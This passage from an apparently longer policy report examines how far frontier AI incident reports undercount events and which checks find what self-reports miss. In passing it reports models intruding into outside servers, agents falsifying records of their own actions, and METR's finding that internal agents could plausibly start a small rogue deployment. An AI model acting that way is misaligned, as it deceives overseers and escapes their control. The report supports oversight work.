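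The inspector general's reviewers decided which 15 events were reportable, so the last step includes the hospitals' mistakes of judgement. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Hospitals reported four of the nine infections covered by Medicare's rules, although they risked losing part of their Medicare payments by not reporting. When the inspector general asked about the other five, hospitals either wrongly believed that the rules didn't apply or could not tell whether anyone had reported the infections. A larger penalty might persuade a hospital to check more carefully, but it would not correct a mistaken belief.

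An earlier study, also cited by HHS OIG, shows how much reporting depends on detection. States required hospitals to report 35 of the study's 293 harm events, and hospitals reported 3. They had not identified most of the 35.

### What zero reports can mean

Suppose the number of relevant events in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Call the expected number of events λ, and suppose that each event has the same chance p of being reported. The number of reports then also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of pλ, and the chance of receiving no reports is:

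P(0) = e^(−pλ)

The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which this chance falls to 5%. That happens when pλ = −ln(0.05), or about 3, so the bound is about 3/p.

| Share of events reported (p) | Upper bound on expected events after zero reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.168 | 18 |
| 0.06 (the median for drug reactions) | 50 |

A bound of 18 means that if the expected number of events were higher than 18, a year without reports would be surprising. It doesn't mean that 18 events probably happened, because a regulator would also receive no reports if there had been no events.

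The right value of p, and therefore what an official count of zero implies, depends on which events the reader wants to count. If they want to count all serious unauthorised actions by models, the hypothetical 0.168 may be reasonable, because the law doesn't cover many such actions. If they only want to count incidents that met the definition in California's SB 53, the middle step only accounts for developers' mistakes. If that step's share were 0.9, p would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.5, and the bound would be 6.

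The calculation relies on assumptions that may not hold for AI:

- Events are independent. A single mistake in setting up a test can lead to several intrusions. If events came in batches of three, and a developer always reported or missed a whole batch, the bound of 18 would apply to batches and allow about 54 events.
- Every event has the same chance of being reported. In practice, a developer may be likelier to report a break-in at another company than a model that deceived its own staff.
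- Developers report or miss each event separately. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a developer reports everything and a 50% chance that it reports nothing. The average p is still 0.5, but the chance of zero reports never falls below 50%, however many events occur. There is then no upper bound at all.
- Someone knows p. For AI laboratories, nobody does.

Rosenman and colleagues used a similar model for injuries, with a Poisson total and a fixed chance that each source records a case. They also found cases in other databases at some Michigan companies that had reported no injuries or illnesses to the survey. After the researchers weighted the sample to represent the whole state, these cases made up about 10% of all the cases they found.

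### Would AI laboratories report more?

Frontier AI differs from these older systems in ways that could make reporting more complete. Very few companies train models large enough for the new laws to cover, so a regulator could talk to all of them regularly. Most of these companies are also large, and large employers tend to report a higher share of injuries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percentage of claims reported in the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* shows that employers with at least 1,000 workers reported 86% of claims, compared with 61% for those with 11 to 49. Larger nursing homes did not report more completely, however, since the largest missed 45% of falls and the smallest 42%.

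Because frontier AI has so few reporters, a single laboratory that fails to report could leave a large share of the world's serious incidents uncounted, whereas a missing hospital report barely affects a national total.

AI companies also log much of what their models do, so they can search for an event months later. There is much less to search when a doctor never connects a rash with a new drug. But records alone are not enough. In the hospital study, reviewers found the missed harm in patients' existing medical records, and Anthropic's first search for intrusions overlooked one that was already in its transcripts.

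The most severe events might seem too conspicuous to miss. The evidence for this is mixed:

- In Sweden, the official register captured 79% of injuries that led to a hospital stay and 70% of those that needed no specialist or hospital care.
- In studies of general practice, the median undercount was 80% for serious drug reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious ones.
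- US hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, according to Fierce Healthcare.
- Every fall in the nursing home study had put someone in hospital, and homes still left out 43%.

A serious AI incident can also go unnoticed. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached about its models' intrusions had noticed anything.

Three other features of AI make complete reporting less likely. The first is that many failures are new. Hospitals have had decades to define harm, but staff had not considered 46% of the events they missed to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind that was not standard practice to record. Staff at an AI laboratory have fewer precedents. In June 2026, less than two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw agents using an improvised message board and let the test continue.

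Many AI failures also happen inside the company. Injured workers may claim compensation, and hospitals bill Medicare for treating broken hips, which gave researchers a second set of records. When a model misbehaves in an internal test, there may be no claim, bill or injured person. A report is then less likely, and the undercount is harder to measure because the only records may belong to the developer.

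Finally, a report can bring legal trouble or bad publicity. Boden and Ozonoff suggest that employers may fear that a high injury rate will bring an inspection. Nursing homes have a reason to omit falls because the government publishes their fall rates and uses them in its ratings. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so developers have less reason to fear publicity, but they may still worry about fines and lawsuits.

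These factors can't be added up into a number, but they suggest that the largest gaps in reporting will come from incidents that developers fail to notice or decide fall outside the rules. Both carry less risk than knowingly staying silent and are easier to do honestly. Regulators closely watch a small number of developers, so one that knows it has a reportable incident will probably find it hard to stay silent for long.

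### Why no single correction factor works

Undercounts measured in other fields can't reliably correct the AI figures, because they give very different estimates and the AI reports don't show which is closest. Suppose California receives two reports in a year. Dividing by the share of falls that nursing homes report (57%) gives an estimate of about 4 incidents. Dividing by the hypothetical 16.8% gives 12, and dividing by the median reporting rate for drug reactions (6%) gives 33.

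Reporting varies widely even within one system. Under the same federal rules, nursing homes did not report 21% of serious falls in South Dakota and 61% in California. A Bureau of Labor Statistics breakdown by industry found that the share of workers' compensation claims that employers included in the injury survey ranged from 48% in information and finance to 84% in state government. Rosenman and colleagues concluded that no single factor could correct the survey across types of injury and illness, and Boden and Ozonoff would not apply their results from six states to the rest of the country. There is even less reason to apply these results to AI laboratories, where the events, rules and records are all different.

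A correction factor would also go out of date as reporting changed. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that hospitals' systems had recorded 14% of harm events among Medicare patients in October 2008. Ten years later the figure was at least 35%, though the later study also counted other surveillance systems, which may explain part of the increase. The share of patients harmed barely changed over that time, from 27% to 25%. If each harmed patient had one event, hospitals would have recorded about 38 events per 1,000 patients in 2008 and 88 in 2018, and anyone who looked only at those records would have thought that harm had more than doubled.

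AI incident reports could rise over the next few years even if models behave no worse, because developers have improved their monitoring since the attack on Hugging Face and two more states will begin requiring reports in 2027. A fall in reports would be just as ambiguous, because either safer models or less thorough searches would produce it.

Comparisons between companies are riskier still, because poor reporting makes a company look safe. Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates had left out almost two-thirds of the serious falls in the study, while those with the highest rates had left out about one-third. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found the same pattern among home health agencies. One large nursing home in New York reported 3 of its 13 serious falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it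 had the government's top rating of five stars. A public ranking of AI laboratories by the number of incidents they report could also reward underreporting.

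## Which checks find what self-reports miss?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, works only if somebody can check what developers report. Its approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its recommendations on the motto "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the state therefore trusts companies to manage their own risks for now, but checks their claims and gathers evidence for better rules later.

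So far, independent checking is weaker than disclosure. ARI points out that the 2025 report warned that transparency alone was insufficient and that independent verification was necessary. But SB 53 requires no outside audit. Large developers only have to disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing risks, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, so a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

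### Third-party audits

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company using records, systems or staff that the public can't reach. What it can find depends on its access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four kinds:

- Black-box: the auditor asks the model questions and reads the answers.
- Grey-box: the auditor also sees part of how the model works, such as its written reasoning.
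- White-box: the auditor can inspect the model's weights and internal activity.
- Outside-the-box: the auditor sees material around the model, such as logs, source code, training data and internal documents.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. That can be enough to contradict a claim about how a model behaves. But an auditor would need the logs to discover that a model had broken into another company's server in January, because no amount of questioning would reveal it.

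Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, although they are frank about its weaknesses.

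#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The non-profit METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In an early one, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions in the public version were justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions during the review process.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages missing from the public version and judged that publishing them would have cost Anthropic something without telling the public much more about the risk. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions, which revealed details that readers of the report could not have known:

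- Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for signs that they rewarded seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4% of them, though staff had done a basic check of those by hand.
- A test of whether the model could secretly complete a side task had methodological problems. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported.

The test result made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic was not hiding bad news. METR nevertheless became slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed problems. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it thought several supporting claims were weak.

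Another review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found a false statement in Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Five had initially answered differently, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify, but one of the five never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that 15 employees thought the model did not meet the threshold and one had not said. METR called this a significant issue with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

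A bigger flaw in the survey was that its lowest option was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of such automation. The review began on March 6 and came out on May 8, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

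Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers might have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive information.

Reviews like these also depend on someone asking for them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

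#### A review of four companies

METR had more independence in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

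The companies had no right to approve the final report. They did have other ways to influence it:

- Any company could leave without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.
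- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Companies' right to withdraw without public notice could bias a series of audits. Suppose six companies join and the two with the worst findings withdraw. Readers would see four fairly reassuring accounts and have no reason to suspect that two were missing.

An auditor can also miss what the company has missed. Anthropic learned of its model's January intrusion only in August, so it could not have told METR about it during this exercise. An auditor would have had to search the transcripts independently to find it. But preparing for an outside review can turn up missed cases, as it did with this intrusion.

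METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October 2026.

#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

AI developers usually choose their own evaluators and negotiate confidential contracts that set what the evaluators may examine and publish. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can depend on the company for access to its next model. METR says several developers have given it access to their models and tokens to run them.

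Financial auditing shows how fees can compromise an auditor's independence. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. The fees gave Arthur Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and its consulting meant it was partly checking work it had helped to design. More generally, financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

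Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, by a pool that a regulator runs, or by an industry-wide levy. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence about which works best. The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual, while others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and faced random checks. The assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Its results also may not carry over to AI, because judging whether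 a model might deceive its developer is harder than measuring smoke.

People who move between auditors, government and developers create another potential conflict of interest. One writer of Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. Such moves can spread useful knowledge, and there is no sign that these affected the report. But an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to criticise it, so Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before moves in either direction.

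#### The White House Accord

Six companies now have a deadline for hiring an outside auditor. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined President Trump in agreeing to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with four layers of checks on each company, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board. Trump called the pact "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

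The Accord contained no dates. In December, the White House published the following ones, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
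| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance |

The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who starts months later. How much the audits find will depend largely on what those contracts let the auditors see and publish.

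The companies may also struggle to find enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent assessment of frontier AI safety, including government staff. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to get independent evaluations if they can find suitable assessors. A rush to hire could produce audits that merely confirm a company has the right documents. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

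An audit can also go out of date within days because developers often change their systems. A tool called stampr-AI sends queries to a model and checks whether the pattern of its answers has changed. It works without the developer's help, so it could reveal unannounced changes.

### Government testing and inspection

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before and after release under agreements with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Next Web reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models never released to the public. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

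Tests like these can find a dangerous ability that a developer has missed or understated. Brundage and colleagues cite cases where CAISI and its UK counterpart, AISI, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But a tester who sees only the model cannot discover a failure that the company left out of its incident reports.

Outsiders often can't check the government's work either. Fortune (2026) reports that a June executive order lets the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before launch, if developers agree. The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Some secrecy makes sense, since developers could train a model to pass a published test, but it also prevents the public from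 knowing what tests a model has passed.

Governments also find it hard to hire and keep enough experts, and political changes can disrupt their work. CAISI's previous director, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for only four days. Brundage and colleagues therefore prefer private auditors under public supervision. Excessive reliance on Boeing's certification of its own aircraft contributed to the 737 MAX crashes, which shows the danger of delegating too much oversight to private companies.

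Inspectors, unlike testers, can demand a company's records. This makes them better at finding missing cases, as the reviews of patients' records at US hospitals showed. They can also find violations that a weaker check misses, as state auditors did when they re-examined companies under New York City's hiring law.

Regulators have less experience with frontier AI. The EU AI Office has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and California has subpoenaed OpenAI, but these investigations followed a known incident. To find unknown incidents, inspectors would have to examine a sample of records from companies that had reported nothing.

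### Whistleblowers

Employees already have access to information that an auditor would have to negotiate for. They may know that the company decided not to report an incident, or that a published statement contradicts an internal one. In the German wiki case, two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

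SB 53 protects some potential whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to raise such concerns anonymously inside the company.

The main criticism is that too few people qualify. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Take three people who notice that a model has reached the internet without permission:

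| Who notices | Covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules? |
|---|---|
| A researcher who assesses the model for dangerous abilities | Yes |
| An engineer who maintains the servers | Unclear |
| A contractor who labels the model's transcripts | No |

The engineer might be the most likely to notice, because unusual network traffic would show up on the servers. A separate California law protects employees in general if they report a suspected violation to the authorities. That helps the engineer if the company has broken SB 53, but it may not help if the company has kept quiet about something SB 53 doesn't require it to report, as was the case with much of what happened in 2026.

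Whistleblowing would not be a systematic check even with strong protection, because people have to know that an event matters and be willing to risk their careers. A lack of complaints could mean that nothing is wrong or that employees are afraid.

### Reports from people outside the company

Victims, users and cloud providers have their own records, so a regulator could collect reports from them and match these against developers' filings. Suppose outsiders report 20 intrusions by AI agents and developers have reported 12 of them. Some of the other eight may fall outside the rules or be mistakes, but the regulator can ask about each one. It could also compare dates. If a victim contacted the developer in March and the developer says it discovered the incident in June, the report was probably late.

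The evidence that this works comes mostly from other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews reporting in nine of them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports in the database and add information to another 7% that others have also reported.

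Pesticides may be a closer comparison for AI, because the harm can appear far from the manufacturer. A person who falls ill may never contact the company but may well see a doctor. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies contribute information about these illnesses.

The attack on Hugging Face shows that outsiders can know about a frontier AI incident before the developer does. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it was dealing with. Cloud providers could help identify them, because they can usually tell which customer controlled a server at a particular time. SB 53 doesn't require them to report what they know, though.

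Many companies also make it hard for outsiders to report problems directly. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. These policies tell security researchers how to report a flaw and which flaws the company will consider. Piao, Li and Woods found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems specifically.

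The policies also often don't cover the kinds of failure that people report in public. Piao and colleagues compared them with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, most of which involved harmful or false content. Conventional security failures were in scope 91% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations, in which a model presents invented information as fact. Companies can also accept complaints about content through customer support, so these figures don't show that users had no way to report a problem. Companies that develop models tended to have clearer policies than those that build products on them.

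Outsiders can report only the incidents they notice. When a model deceives its own developer in an internal test, there may be no outsider to notice.

### Tamper-resistant logs

A log is useful as evidence only if nobody has changed it. One common way to check this is with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the data. Changing a single character produces a completely different code.

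1. A program records each action an agent takes.
2. Each new record includes the hash of the previous one. If someone alters record 500, its hash no longer matches the one in record 501.
3. Every day, the company sends its latest hash to an outside party. If someone later rewrites the entire log, the new version won't match the hashes the outsider holds.

The outsider never has to see the log, so this reveals no trade secrets. If there is a dispute, an auditor can read the log and check that it hasn't changed since the company wrote it.

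Hashing records doesn't prove that they were true or complete when they were written. OpenAI's agents, for example, sometimes falsified the record of their own actions. If agents write their own logs, a tamper-resistant system preserves any false entries. The recording program therefore has to run where the agents can't reach it. It also has to capture every kind of action, because a hash can't reveal an action that the program didn't record.

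Someone must then search the logs, and a search can miss things, as Anthropic's first one did. Federal agencies recommended tamper-resistant logs to AI developers in October 2026, but nobody appears to have measured yet whether such logs make reports more complete.

### Records requests

Freedom-of-information requests have been most useful for finding AI systems that governments use but don't list. Joanna Redden's register of Canadian government tools, for instance, drew partly on these requests. Anyone can file one, and the company that made the system doesn't need to cooperate.

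Public records requests are much less useful for checking frontier developers, because they don't cover the developers' internal documents. They can uncover what a developer has sent to a public body, such as a contract or a notice about a security breach, but officials may withhold some of it. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from these requests. The state's own review therefore matters more, because nobody else can compare the reports with outside evidence.

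### Penalties and protected reporting

Suppose a company knows about an incident and expects lawsuits and bad publicity to cost it $4 million if the incident becomes public. If it says nothing and someone finds out, it will pay the same $4 million plus a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A company that cared only about money would report the incident only if silence was likely to cost more:

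chance of discovery × cost if discovered > cost of reporting

With these figures, the chance of discovery would have to be above 80% (4/5). There are several ways to lower that number:

| Hypothetical rule | Cost of reporting | Cost if discovered | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $4 million | $5 million | 80% |
| $16 million fine | $4 million | $20 million | 20% |
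| $1 million fine, with legal protection for companies that report | $0.5 million | $5 million | 10% |

Real companies also care about their reputation for honesty and the safety of their products, and a confidential report might never become public. But the example shows why a fine alone does little when outsiders cannot discover the incident, and why protecting companies that report can achieve more than a much larger fine.

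But if a company's report is completely shielded from the courts, people the company has harmed may lose their best evidence. One compromise is to bar them from using the report itself in court but let them prove the same facts in other ways.

Wei and Heim describe this as a conflict between learning from accidents and holding companies responsible for them. A pilot is less likely to admit a mistake to an agency that might fine them for it. Few of the systems they reviewed try to do both, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. US aviation has separate systems. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Pilots can also report to NASA, which removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

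A government could require frontier AI developers to report serious incidents or face a fine, and direct confidential reports of near misses to an agency with no power to punish. The evidence for this approach comes only from other industries. Removing names can hide who filed a report in aviation, which has thousands of pilots, but there are so few frontier developers that an official could probably guess which one filed it.

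### Does outside scrutiny change what companies do?

The clearest example in AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested software from three companies that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the published study named the companies. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies.

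| Company | Named in first audit? | Errors for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and improved considerably. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, had error rates similar to those of the named companies before the first audit. This suggests that public criticism made a difference, but Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon or Kairos and so could not tell whether they were improving too. The follow-up also used the same photographs as the first audit, so the named companies may have improved more on the test than in everyday use.

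These audits needed only black-box access, and anyone could repeat them. But outsiders can't easily see whether a company accused of hiding an incident has changed its behavior.

The best evidence about disclosure comes from mining. Since 2010, mine operators that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their safety records in their financial reports, although almost all of this information was already on a government website. *The real effects of mandated dissemination of non-financial information through financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file. Safety citations and injuries at the filing companies' mines each fell by more than a tenth relative to the other mines, and productivity fell slightly. The researchers think the rule worked mainly by making more people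 aware of the safety problems.

This suggests that where AI companies disclose information matters, as well as whether they disclose it. But the mines' records included the results of government inspections, so the companies were publicising information that someone else had checked. A rule that made AI developers repeat their own incident counts in financial reports might instead encourage them to count fewer incidents.

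### Matching checks to shortfalls

The table uses the five shortfalls from the delivery-robot example. "Partly" means a check can find or prevent the shortfall only in some cases, such as when an auditor has access to logs. The last column shows where the evidence comes from.

| Check | Missing case | Missing detail | False statement | Late report | Case never required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
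| Third-party audit | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Frontier AI for details and false statements |
| Government testing of models | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Frontier AI |
| Inspection of records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Hospitals and AI hiring tools |
| Whistleblowers | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | A few frontier AI cases |
| Reports from outsiders, matched with filings | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Other industries only, apart from single AI cases |
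| Tamper-resistant logs, if someone searches them | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No measured effect yet |
| Records requests | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Government AI only |
| Penalties for silence | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Other industries only, with mixed results |
| Protected reporting | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Other industries only |
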